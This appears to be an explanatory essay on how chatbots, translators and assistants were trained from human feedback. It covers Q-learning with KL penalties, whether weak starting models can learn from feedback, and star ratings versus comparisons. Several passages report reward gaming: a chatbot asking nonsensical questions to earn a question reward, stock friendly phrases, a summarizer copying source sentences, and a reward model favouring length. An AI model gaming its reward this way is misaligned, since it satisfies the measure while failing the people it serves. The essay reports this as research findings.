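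The log covers only a tiny fraction of the possible replies, so the network has to estimate the value of the rest. Even if its errors average out to zero, taking the maximum selects estimates that are too high. If all 20,000 next tokens are really worth 0.5, and the network's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate will be about 0.9.

This 0.9 goes into the target for the preceding token, making that target too high by 0.2 after the discount. The preceding token may now look better than the alternatives only because of this error, and its inflated value enters the target for the token before it. The errors build up as training continues.

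A chatbot learning from live users would soon correct its overestimates. It would say the overvalued words, get a disappointing reaction and lower its estimate, so overvaluing untried words would even help it explore. A fixed log never supplies that reaction, so the finished chatbot favors certain words precisely because there is no evidence about them.

### How the KL penalty and dropout correct this

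Jaques and colleagues made two corrections. The main one was the KL penalty, with the pretrained model as the reference. In Q-learning, the penalty changes the reward for each token to

r / c + log p(a | s) − log π(a | s)

where p is the pretrained model, π is the chatbot in training, and c sets the strength of the penalty (they used 2). If the pretrained model gives a token a probability of one in ten, log p is −2.3. For a token with a probability of one in a million, it is −13.8. An overestimate of 0.4 is far too small to make up the difference, so the chatbot has little reason to choose words that would be strange in context. The last term rewards the chatbot for spreading its probability over several tokens, which discourages it from settling on a few stock phrases.

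One version of the method also replaced the maximum in the target with a soft maximum, which uses all the estimates but gives more weight to the high ones. A single overestimate therefore distorts the target less.

The other correction used dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units. The researchers ran the network that estimates future reward five times, with different units switched off each time, and used the lowest estimate. If the log contains many examples similar to a reply, the five estimates will be close together, perhaps between 0.48 and 0.52, and taking the lowest changes little. For an unfamiliar reply, they might range from 0.1 to 0.9, and taking the lowest makes the chatbot pessimistic about a reply it would otherwise have been optimistic about.

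A chatbot trained without the KL penalty learned to ask questions constantly and to make every reply the maximum 30 tokens long. Its reply to "hey, what's up?" included the question "where did you say to me?", which makes no sense but gets the full point because it has a question word and a question mark. Better estimates of future reward would not have fixed this, because the chatbot had correctly learned how the question reward worked. The KL penalty helped because it lowered the score of such sentences even when they earned the full question reward. A chatbot trained with the penalty answered the same greeting by wishing the user a great day.

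### What the test users thought

For the 2020 test, the researchers recruited 80 crowd workers, who talked to each chatbot for at least six turns and gave 600 ratings in total. The workers rated quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy on seven-point scales, so a chatbot's total could range from 5 to 35. The researchers also recorded the workers' votes and computed a score for their reactions during the conversation, such as positive sentiment and laughter. The table gives votes and reactions in standard deviations from the average.

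| Chatbot | Total rating (95% interval) | Votes | Reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no reinforcement learning | 16.03 ± 1.93 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| Q-learning | 8.70 ± 0.97 | −0.16 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with dropout | 9.38 ± 1.31 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
| Q-learning restricted to words sampled from the pretrained model | 10.17 ± 1.29 | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| KL penalty, ordinary maximum | 12.18 ± 1.59 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
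| KL penalty, soft maximum | 11.30 ± 1.63 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

The KL penalty made a clear difference among the chatbots trained with reinforcement learning, while dropout alone did little. But all of these chatbots had a lower total score than the pretrained model they started from. The same happened with a second, better pretrained model, which scored 18.59, while the best chatbot after reinforcement learning scored 14.67.

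The penalised chatbots had been trained to draw positive reactions, and people did react to them more positively than to the pretrained model, but gave them lower ratings and fewer favourable votes. Jaques and colleagues blamed repetition, since the largest gap was in diversity (4.05 for the pretrained model and 2.65 for the best penalised chatbot). They suspected that the chatbots had learned from a small log to keep returning to the few topics that had earned high rewards. They also conceded that their rewards probably did not cover everything that makes a good conversation.

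### Did reactions work better than votes?

In 2019, the group argued that asking people to state their preferences, for example by pressing a button, "does not scale", and cited the work of Christiano and colleagues as an example of this approach. As evidence, they reported that users seldom voted even though the instructions encouraged it, and that a chatbot trained only on votes scored 13.00 (±1.65), compared with 15.40 (±1.49) for one trained only on users' sentiment.

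The 2020 results, from a different pretrained model, support the claim less. The chatbot trained on votes scored 14.53 and the one trained on sentiment 14.40, a negligible difference given intervals of about two points on either side. The best result, 15.48, came from a reward for avoiding repetition, which a computer can calculate without users' reactions. Jaques and colleagues still concluded that reactions scale better than votes, because every message contains some sentiment but few replies receive a vote.

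These experiments support the narrower conclusion that people rarely cast unpaid votes when voting interrupts a conversation. The researchers used the votes directly as rewards, so the chatbot learned nothing about people's preferences from replies that received no vote. A reward model or paid raters could have filled that gap, but the comparison included neither. The votes had also already helped the researchers decide which reactions to reward.

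### Pleasant conversation and useful answers

The chatbots with the KL penalty became more polite, cheerful and supportive. One trained to make users laugh was the most supportive and cheerful of all, and one trained to get long messages from users became very polite. Neither was the best at what it was trained to do. Friendly phrases fit almost any point in a conversation and often get a friendly response, so a chatbot can get rewards by using them even if its replies depend little on what the user said. This may also partly explain the repetition.

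People are often polite even to a chatbot that talks nonsense. When the chatbot without the penalty produced a string of broken phrases, the user replied, "thanks, i appreciate that." In the 2020 test, users' reactions did not distinguish the chatbot they liked best from the one they liked least. The type without the penalty had the lowest rating, but its reaction score (0.01) was slightly above the pretrained model's (−0.04).

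A reward for useful answers depends much more on the content of the reply. In the Facebook experiment on films, an answer that named the wrong actor earned nothing, however charming it was. OpenAI's contractors compared answers to the same request and could prefer one because it did what the customer had asked. The people who talked to the MIT chatbots had no request for them to fulfil, so their reactions could teach the chatbots a manner of speaking but very little about how to carry out instructions. *Deep RL with Hierarchical Action Exploration for Dialogue Generation*, from 2023, still used similar signals, with automatic measures that included the length of replies, question marks and words of surprise such as "Wow".

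Users' reactions helped identify bad replies. A user who asks "What are you talking about?" has almost certainly received one, and the satisfaction model of Hancock and colleagues detected such moments reliably. Finding replies good enough to imitate was harder, and training on approved replies reduced accuracy. Their chatbot improved because it asked the user for a better answer when it detected a probable mistake.

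## Were the starting models too weak?

Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model produces, so training has no direct way to favour an excellent answer that the model never samples. If this explanation is right, translation systems and chatbots could not have become assistants because they almost never produced the kind of answer an assistant should give.

### How long it takes to find a good answer

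Suppose the best output for some input has a probability of one in a million. The model needs a million samples on average to produce it once. The chance that it has appeared is 50% after 693,000 samples and 95% after about 3 million.

Finding the answer once also raises its probability only slightly. If the model stores one adjustable number for each output, a reward of 1 with a step size of 0.1 raises the probability from one in a million to at most about 1.2 in a million.

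Supervised training can greatly shorten the search by making each correct token more probable. A model that gives each correct token of a ten-token sentence a probability of 25% will produce the sentence about once in a million attempts. At 50% per token, it will do so about once in a thousand attempts, and at 80%, about once in nine. An untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over 30,000 tokens would produce the sentence less than once in 10⁴⁴ attempts. Kreutzer and colleagues therefore recommended pretraining on existing translations, so that the model mostly produces reasonable outputs before people start rating them.

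The same limit applies to InstructGPT, which answered each prompt about eight times in its last stage of training. An answer it gives one time in ten has a 57% chance of appearing at least once in eight tries, while an answer with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly not appear. But because the same parameters produce every answer, a model that learns to follow one instruction may get better at following others.

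### When every translation earns the same reward

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) argued in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that translation systems had this problem even after supervised training. They simulated a system choosing its next token from a vocabulary of 30,715. They took the starting probabilities from a real translation system and designated one token as correct. Sampling that token earned a reward of 2, sampling any other token that had started in the top ten earned 1, and sampling any of the rest earned nothing.

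They used a step size of 0.1, about a thousand times larger than is usual in translation, because smaller ones brought no improvement. Even then, the correct token became the most probable within 100,000 updates only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose in a million updates, roughly the number they estimated a real system goes through. When a real system's first choice was wrong, the correct token was outside its top three about half the time.

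Instead, tokens that were already probable became more probable. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect, and it occurs even if every token gets the same reward. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, and both always get a reward of 1. Nine times in ten, the model samples the common token and makes it slightly more probable. When it samples the rare token, the update is nine times as large in the other direction. These updates cancel out on average, but most of them make the common token more probable. If a run drifts towards the common token, the model samples the rare token less often, so the large updates that could reverse the drift become less frequent.

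The researchers then trained a full German-to-English system. Its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73 when the reward was based on BLEU, and to 30.72 when every translation received a reward of 1. A constant reward contains no information about quality, so they suspected that the BLEU reward had taught the system very little and that the improvement came from more peaked probabilities. They concluded that reinforcement learning was likely to help only if the starting system was already "nearly" correct.

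The simulation makes learning harder than it is in practice in one respect, because it treats each choice of token separately, while in a real network what the system learns from one sentence can help with another. It also assumes that only one token is correct, though most sentences have several good translations. The constant-reward result is stronger evidence, but in the eBay experiment, real BLEU scores worked better than shuffled ones on product titles that were new to the system.

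### The reply from Kiegeland and Kreutzer

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) suggested in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that rewards make little difference when a system practises on material it has already learned. They compared two German-to-English systems, one trained on TED talks and the other on data from a 2015 translation workshop. Both then received BLEU scores as rewards for their translations of TED talks.

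| Further training on TED talks | BLEU, system trained on TED talks | BLEU, system trained on workshop data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus the average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| BLEU rewards for five translations of each sentence | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Reference translations | not tested | 29.38 |

The system already trained on TED talks gained very little from any reward. The other gained up to 6.7 points, about three-quarters of what it gained from the reference translations. The constant reward made the second system's probabilities more peaked than any informative reward did, but it improved neither system, so peakiness cannot explain the gains.

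When only one translation per sentence was scored, subtracting the average reward almost doubled the second system's gain. Scoring five translations per sentence worked best but is hard to arrange with real users.

A system with a BLEU score of 20 is far from nearly correct, so the original conclusion was too strong. But Kiegeland and Kreutzer agreed that the starting system matters. They wrote that every method they tested would fail from scratch, because a randomly initialised network would never produce a translation with a score above zero. The second system also learned more when the researchers made it explore less by staying closer to its most probable words. They attributed this to the difference between TED talks and the system's training data.

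*Neural Machine Translation*, a 2019 survey, reports that reinforcement learning had produced gains in isolated experiments but seldom improved the better translation systems. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) found the training unstable, though it reported the best result to date on a Chinese-to-English test. These systems translated well before they received any feedback. If feedback added little, it is more likely that they had already learned most of what a BLEU score could offer from the reference translations than that they were too weak to begin with.

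### Translators with one pass of training

In 2017, Nguyen and colleagues tested starting from a weak model. Earlier work suggested that policy-gradient training would struggle with a poorly trained network, which assigns about the same probability to many words and so explores almost at random. They stopped supervised training after one pass through the data, compared with ten for their best network, and then trained the weaker network on simulated ratings.

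The weak networks gained more than the fully trained ones, which surprised the researchers. The average score of the weak networks' translations during training rose by 7.07 points for German and 3.60 for Chinese, compared with 2.82 and 1.08 for the fully trained networks. On new sentences, however, the weak networks gained only 1.61 and 0.92 points, while one pass of training on reference translations added 3.94 and 2.31.

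Part of the difference between the two measures probably comes from how the network's words were selected. During training, they were sampled in proportion to their probabilities, but on new sentences the most probable word was always used. A weak network's sampled words are often much worse than its most probable ones. Raising the probability of those top words therefore improves the sampled translations a lot, even if the top words themselves stay the same. Some of the 7.07 points may come from the peakiness effect. The researchers could have checked for this by training with a constant reward. The network was also partly relearning sentences it had already seen once.

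The experiment refutes the claim that feedback helps only a nearly correct translator. But it is much weaker evidence about a network that cannot do the task at all, because even one pass through the reference translations teaches a good deal of translation. Even after feedback, the weak network's German translations scored only about 26 on the training measure, while the fully trained network had scored 38 before receiving any.

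### Feedback at different model sizes

Researchers at Anthropic compared models of different sizes in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowd workers talked to language models and chose the better of two replies at each turn. The researchers used these choices to train models with up to 52 billion parameters, then gave them public tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

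Feedback training lowered the scores of the small models on most of these tests. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt included no worked examples, and scored about the same as before when it included some. The pattern was the same for writing Python programs, although the feedback contained hardly any code. The improvement in programming was modest, and giving the largest model a suitable prompt worked slightly better than feedback training. Bai and colleagues warned that researchers who studied only small models could reach the wrong conclusions about large ones.

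These results fit the idea that a weak model has less to gain from feedback. But the crowd workers had judged replies from models with 52 billion parameters, so their feedback may have been less suitable for small models that write differently. The tests also measured knowledge and skills, not how much people liked the replies. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) had reported in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that the benefits of simpler interventions also grew with model size.

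InstructGPT shows that a helpful model does not have to be very large. Ouyang and colleagues trained versions with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and contractors preferred each one to the GPT-3 model of the same size. On a test of truthfulness, the smallest did slightly worse than its GPT-3 counterpart, while the larger two did better than theirs. Demonstrations and feedback apparently taught the smallest model to answer in a way people liked without making it more truthful.

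Even 1.3 billion parameters was large by the standards of translation research. The network that Nguyen and colleagues used had about 80 million, judging by its dimensions. The models' training data probably mattered more than their size. GPT-3 was trained on many kinds of internet text, so it could already do some of what people asked. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it about the purpose of a list in a short program, it answered the question about half the time. In the example they printed, it wrote four multiple-choice options instead. Feedback can easily make a behavior reliable when the model already produces it half the time.

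A network trained only to translate TED talks would almost never explain a program or write a short story on request. The film subtitles and Reddit conversations used to train chatbots covered more kinds of language, but included few examples of someone carrying out an instruction. The starting models were therefore a serious obstacle to building a general assistant, even where they were good enough to learn from feedback on their own task.

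### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Since 2025, researchers have disputed whether reinforcement learning can take even a large language model beyond its starting abilities. Most of their experiments use mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answer and give a reward of 1 or 0. To find out what a model could do before this training, they let it attempt each problem many times and measure pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

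Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest problems it had solved on another test, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that training had made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones, and had made some rare solutions disappear.

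*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found a similar result with a smaller model. It examined 29 problems that the model answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards. The untrained model solved each at least once in 64 attempts.

There are exceptions. In Anthropic's 2022 experiment, the largest model stayed ahead of its starting version on Python problems even when both had many attempts. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) tested trained models on problems that their base models had failed to solve. Three small models solved fewer than 10%, and a larger one solved 21%. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model trained in stages learned to solve every problem in one specially designed family.

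Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) offered a way to reconcile these findings in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. The pretraining problems needed between two and ten operations. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length made correct answers more frequent but did not increase the share solved within 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, increased the share of longer problems they solved. The models could not learn from problems much harder than that.

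They also tested how much pretraining data from a particular context a model needs before reinforcement learning can teach it to solve harder problems in that context. Reinforcement learning worked when problems set in that context made up 1% of the data, but not when they made up 0.1% or less. A model may therefore need only a little relevant data, but the translation systems had none for most of what people ask an assistant to do.

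Some recent results resemble the constant-reward experiment of Choshen and colleagues. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a mathematics model from the Qwen family that gained 21.4 percentage points on a test after training with random rewards, compared with 29.1 after training with correct ones. Models from two other families improved little or got worse. The Qwen model may have memorised the test, since it could complete 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of each, while a Llama model could complete only 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes that random rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers, though other researchers attribute the gains to the training algorithm or the strength of the starting model.

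*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave two versions of one model, saved at different points in pretraining, identical sample answers and random rewards, but their results differed. An improvement after feedback training can therefore come from the starting model, so researchers need to compare it with training on random or shuffled rewards to tell how much the model learned from the feedback.

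In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to help models with problems they never solve. A common reinforcement learning method has the model attempt a problem several times and compares each reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average of 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The researchers had a teacher model write solutions to a few problems at or just beyond the limit of the student model's ability. They trained the student on these solutions, then used reinforcement learning, and repeated the process three times. On average, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose 9.8 percentage points above the base model's, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

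The demonstrations that OpenAI's contractors wrote for InstructGPT had a similar use, since they made good answers more common before reinforcement learning began.

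## Were comparisons better than star ratings?

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on rankings, while eBay's star ratings had failed to improve a translation system. A common explanation is that people are poor at giving scores but good at choosing the better of two outputs. The idea goes back at least to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone published a theory of comparative judgement.

But eBay and OpenAI differed in more than the question they asked. eBay's shoppers had no instructions and little reason to answer carefully, whereas OpenAI tested its contractors before hiring them and paid them. Better feedback could come from the form of the question, the people who answer it, or how a company trains and supervises them.

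### Ratings and comparisons of the same translations

After the eBay experiment, Kreutzer and colleagues tested both star ratings and comparisons in a controlled study. They translated German sentences from TED talks with two systems, one trained on general text and the other also trained on TED talks. They kept 400 pairs of translations that were similar in length but clearly different in quality, as measured by an automatic score based on the character sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

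Sixteen university students who were fluent in both languages rated the 800 translations one at a time, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Fourteen students saw the translations in pairs and chose the better one or said they had no preference. Neither group saw a reference translation. A quarter of the items appeared twice, in different parts of the test, to check whether each student judged them consistently.

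The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is how much the ratings of the same translation differ, and D_e is how much they would differ if all the ratings were shuffled among the translations. Full agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

| Krippendorff's alpha | Five-point ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
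| Between raters, scores standardised | 0.28 | not possible |
| Between raters, without the inconsistent ones | 0.51 (8 raters left) | 0.39 (5 raters left) |
| Between raters, without the most disputed items | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Raters with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |

The students agreed little with one another in either task. They were more consistent with themselves when comparing, but with so few raters this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). They also found comparing slightly easier, giving it 5.7 on a scale where 10 meant very easy, against 4.8 for rating.

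Removing inconsistent raters helped the star ratings more than the comparisons. This result is fragile because it depends on eight people in one group and five in the other, and the researchers used a different cut-off for each group. When they instead removed the translations that raters disagreed on most, comparisons had a small lead.

Rating and comparing translations were hard for different reasons. Students who rated single translations struggled to weigh one kind of error against another. For example, they disagreed widely about a fluent translation that left out the second of two sentences. Students who compared translations had trouble when the two were similar, or bad in similar ways. They all preferred "multicellular communities" to "multi-tent communities", but were split between two awkward versions of a sentence about a man called Heinrich.

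### How standardising removes a rater's bias

Some raters are stricter than others, which lowers agreement even when they have the same opinion of the translations. Suppose a lenient rater and a strict one score the same four translations:

| Translation | Lenient rater | Strict rater | Either rater, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 1.41 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 1 | −1.41 |

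These raters agree about which translations are better and by how much, but they never give a translation the same score. Alpha for their raw scores is −0.17, which means agreement is worse than chance. To standardise the scores, a researcher subtracts each rater's average (4 for the lenient rater and 2 for the strict one) and divides by that rater's standard deviation (0.71 for both). The scores are then identical, and alpha is 1. The division matters when one rater uses the whole scale and another stays near the middle.

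Standardising the star ratings raised the students' alpha from 0.23 to 0.28. The improvement was statistically significant but small, so differences in strictness explained only a little of the students' disagreement. The standardised ratings had a higher alpha than comparisons, which scored 0.24, but the difference was not significant.

Comparisons don't need to be corrected for a rater's strictness, because a strict rater is equally strict with both translations. Other habits still affect comparisons, such as answering "no preference" whenever the choice is hard, and Kreutzer and colleagues had no way to correct for them.

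Standardising also needs many ratings from each person. It works for students who each score hundreds of translations, but not for a shopper who rates a single product title, because one rating is too few to estimate that person's average.

### What the reward models learned

The researchers trained one reward model on the standardised ratings, averaged across students, and another on the comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry formula. They then had both models score 1,314 new translations and checked the scores against translation edit rate, which measures how much editing a translation needs to match a reference. A good reward model gives high scores to translations that need little editing, so a perfect rank correlation would be −1. The correlation was −0.22 for the model trained on ratings and −0.13 for the one trained on comparisons.

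The researchers then used each reward model to train the general translation system with reinforcement learning. The table shows the results on new TED talks, next to results from simulated feedback, which they computed from reference translations.

| Source of the reward | BLEU, human feedback | BLEU, simulated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| The 800 scores, without a reward model | 27.5 | 27.5 |
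| Reward model trained on comparisons | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Reward model trained on ratings | 28.1 | 28.2 |
| Exact scores for every new translation | not tested | 32.5 |

Ratings beat comparisons by 0.3 points, although the common explanation implies that comparisons should have won. The students' reliability cannot be the reason, because ratings led by about as much when a computer supplied error-free feedback of both kinds. A more likely cause is that ratings carried more information. They gave the reward model a separate score for each of the 800 translations, while comparisons gave it one result for each of the 400 pairs. The simulated comparisons were also weak. If one translation had a BLEU score of 0.6 and the other 0.3, the researchers' formula gave a preference of only 57% for the first.

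Human error made almost no difference either, lowering the result for ratings from 28.2 to 28.1. The small number of judgements lowered it far more. The system reached 32.5 when it had exact scores for every translation it tried, about four points more than with a reward model trained on 800 simulated scores.

Part of the gain may have come from computed scores rather than from the students' judgments. Because 800 translations were too few to train a reward model, the researchers added 90,000 translations of other texts, with scores computed by comparison with reference translations, and drew 80% of the training examples from these. They did not report results for a reward model trained on the added examples alone, so it is unclear how much the students contributed.

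Automatic metrics also scored both the reward models and the finished translations. If the students valued something that these metrics miss, a reward model that learned it would not have scored higher for it. And the pairs had been chosen to differ clearly, whereas two outputs from a single system are often hard to tell apart.

### Why OpenAI stopped asking for scores

Ziegler and colleagues also began with ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, when they trained language models to continue stories and summarise texts. They found that people had difficulty making fine distinctions consistently. Two good workers often ranked the outputs in a similar order but gave them different scores, so the researchers had to adjust the scores before training.

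The scores also drifted as the model improved. A summary that looks like a 7 next to poor ones may look like a 5 once most summaries are good. The reward model would then learn from old and new scores that meant different things. A comparison avoids this because the worker judges the outputs side by side.

Careless workers were also much harder to detect with ratings than with comparisons. If most honest scores are 7 or 8, someone who enters 7 every time without reading will seem to agree with everyone else. But someone who chooses among four outputs without reading them will pick the same one as a careful worker only about a quarter of the time.

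OpenAI therefore showed workers four outputs and asked them to choose the best. Reading a long article takes most of the effort, and a worker who reads it once and picks the best of four summaries supplies three comparisons, since the chosen summary beats each of the others. In tests with artificial tasks, comparisons were "almost as useful" as scores. OpenAI gave up some information to get feedback it could check, whereas people usually give a different reason for preferring comparisons.

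### Later tests on the same material

For several years, no public dataset collected for training reward models had both ratings and comparisons of the same assistant answers. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA supplied one in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), using annotators hired through Scale AI. Each annotator read a prompt and two answers, rated both answers on five-point scales, and then said whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other. Three to five people judged most pairs.

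The researchers trained reward models on both kinds of feedback, each starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that each require picking the better of two answers.

| Training of the reward model | RewardBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ignoring how much better | 91.5 |
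| Comparisons, weighted by how much better | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

Weighting multiplies the usual loss for a pair by 1, 2 or 3, so a mistake about a "much better" answer counts three times as much as one about a "slightly better" answer. With this weighting, comparisons worked almost as well as ratings. Wang and colleagues concluded that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information the annotators gave.

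Each format recorded something the other missed. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. This may be why using both kinds of feedback worked best. But the same annotators had rated both answers just before comparing them, so the comparisons were not independent of the ratings.

It is also hard to tell from this dataset whether people compare more reliably than they rate. Annotators agreed moderately on the raw comparisons, with a kappa of 0.49. The researchers then dropped outlying judgements and excluded pairs that had divided the annotators, which was bound to raise agreement. It rose to 0.88, compared with 0.79 for the helpfulness ratings.

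Two newer studies found a clearer advantage for comparisons. In machine translation, *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) had annotators either mark the errors in one translation at a time or judge two translations side by side. Annotators agreed with each other more when they saw both translations. When they only had to rank the two, they declared more ties, which hid small differences in quality.

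The other study, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings both by comparing them and by rating them. Five experts judged each category of painting on qualities such as composition and brush technique. The researchers turned each expert's judgements into a ranking and measured how well the rankings matched using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. Kendall's W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.

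Differences in strictness cannot explain this gap, because a strict expert and a lenient one can produce the same ranking. A five-point scale does force ties, since an expert has only five scores for 50 paintings. The experts also made about 12 times as many comparisons as ratings, but Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still did better when they used equal numbers of each.

The researchers still needed ratings to put the paintings on a common scale, because a comparison can show that one landscape is better than another without showing whether either is good. They used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points. Without these, two standard methods of turning comparisons into scores gave noticeably different results.

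Reward models trained only on comparisons have a related weakness, because they infer how much better an answer is from how often raters choose it. Fixing an obvious spelling mistake, which every rater prefers, can therefore get a larger reward than a major improvement that a few raters dislike. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that comparison feedback has fundamental limits, and reports that people preferred models trained on scores, which also did better on benchmarks.

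Comparisons are much less reliable when the outputs are close in quality. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared answers and repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer again 73.9% of the time if they had first called it "much better", but only 58.6% of the time if they had called it "slightly better". The 2018 translation study used pairs chosen to differ clearly, which probably made comparisons more reliable, but they still did not beat ratings.

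### Who answered the questions

Comparisons did not eliminate disagreement between the people judging. In OpenAI's 2019 work, two of the researchers independently chose the same output as the best of four about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. A researcher and a hired worker agreed less than half the time. Some of the disagreement came from the task itself, since even people who had designed it together often disagreed. Expertise did not guarantee agreement on ratings either, as eBay's bilingual experts had shown.

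A more serious problem for OpenAI was that workers and researchers wanted different things. The workers were supposed to choose good summaries, but a model trained on 60,000 of their judgements learned to copy, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. The workers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news, and they liked the first three sentences of the source even better than the model's summaries.

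Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some workers looked for copied sentences because this was a quick way to check accuracy. The researchers had told workers to penalise false statements but had not mentioned copying. The workers' preference for copied sentences had some merit. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, they found 26 accurate from the model that copied, compared with eight from a model trained on human-written summaries.

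More judgements of this kind would not have solved the problem, because the reward model learns the shortcuts that workers share. Measures of agreement between workers cannot reveal these shortcuts either, since workers who take the same shortcut will agree.

Simpler tasks needed much less feedback. When a model was trained on only 5,000 judgements of which story continuation was happiest or most vividly descriptive, people preferred it to the original at least 86% of the time. Happiness and vividness are easier to judge than the quality of a summary, which has to be accurate, complete and readable. For summaries, the researchers suggested asking workers to describe a problem or propose a correction, because people who disagree about which fault is worse may still agree that both exist.

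### How OpenAI supervised its raters

The 2019 system collected judgements while the model was training, so workers had to answer quickly. Scale AI mixed in test questions whose answers its trusted workers had agreed on, and removed workers who did badly on them. But by the time it identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers.

Stiennon and colleagues changed the procedure for their work on summaries in 2020. They collected judgements in large batches and retrained the model between batches, which left time to check the data. They also worked much more closely with the people who supplied it:

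- **Preparation.** The researchers compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements before writing the instructions.
- **Selection.** New workers went through paid training, in which they sometimes saw at once which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed.
- **Reading.** Workers first wrote down what they understood from each summary without seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. They then recorded their choice on a nine-point scale of confidence.
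- **Supervision.** Workers could ask questions in a shared chat room, during office hours and sometimes in video calls. Between 10% and 20% of each person's questions came from a common pool, so the researchers could compare their answers. They dismissed the people with the worst results.

On a sample of comparisons, workers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). Each comparison was a choice between two summaries, so random answers would agree half the time.

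On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement, agreement among researchers on Reddit summaries hardly changed between 2019 and 2020, from 0.48 to 0.46, which suggests that the task had not become much easier. Agreement between researchers and workers rose from at most 0.28 to 0.54. The comparison is rough, because people chose the best of four summaries in 2019 and the better of two in 2020, but closer supervision is the most plausible reason for an improvement of this size.

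Much of the remaining disagreement arose because the choices were difficult. Agreement between workers and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least skilled workers on the hardest pairs of summaries to about 85% for the best workers on the easiest. When researchers discussed a comparison with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time. Before these discussions, they may have had different ideas of what a summary should include.

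OpenAI accepted some of this noise. A majority vote of three workers agreed with the researchers more often than a single worker did (77% against 72%), but the researchers usually paid for one judgement per pair to cover more pairs. Discarding the less confident judgements made the reward model worse, and leaving out the less reliable workers did not help. In the 2018 translation study, keeping only the most consistent students did not raise the final BLEU score either.

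The resulting summaries were much better than those of 2019. People preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with only 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. For the largest model trained on feedback, with 6.7 billion parameters, the figure was still about 65% after the researchers adjusted for the length of its summaries.

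Stiennon and colleagues also tested replacing the reward model with an automatic score. They had a model write many summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score, increasing the number of candidates to optimize the score more strongly. With ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one, quality stopped improving sooner and at a much lower level than with a reward model trained on comparisons. ROUGE scores matched the workers' judgments about 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models, but only about 50%, no better than chance, on summaries from the model trained with feedback.

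The reward model also had faults. It favoured long summaries, and when the researchers optimised too strongly against an early version, people liked the results less and less. But it stayed useful for longer than ROUGE did.

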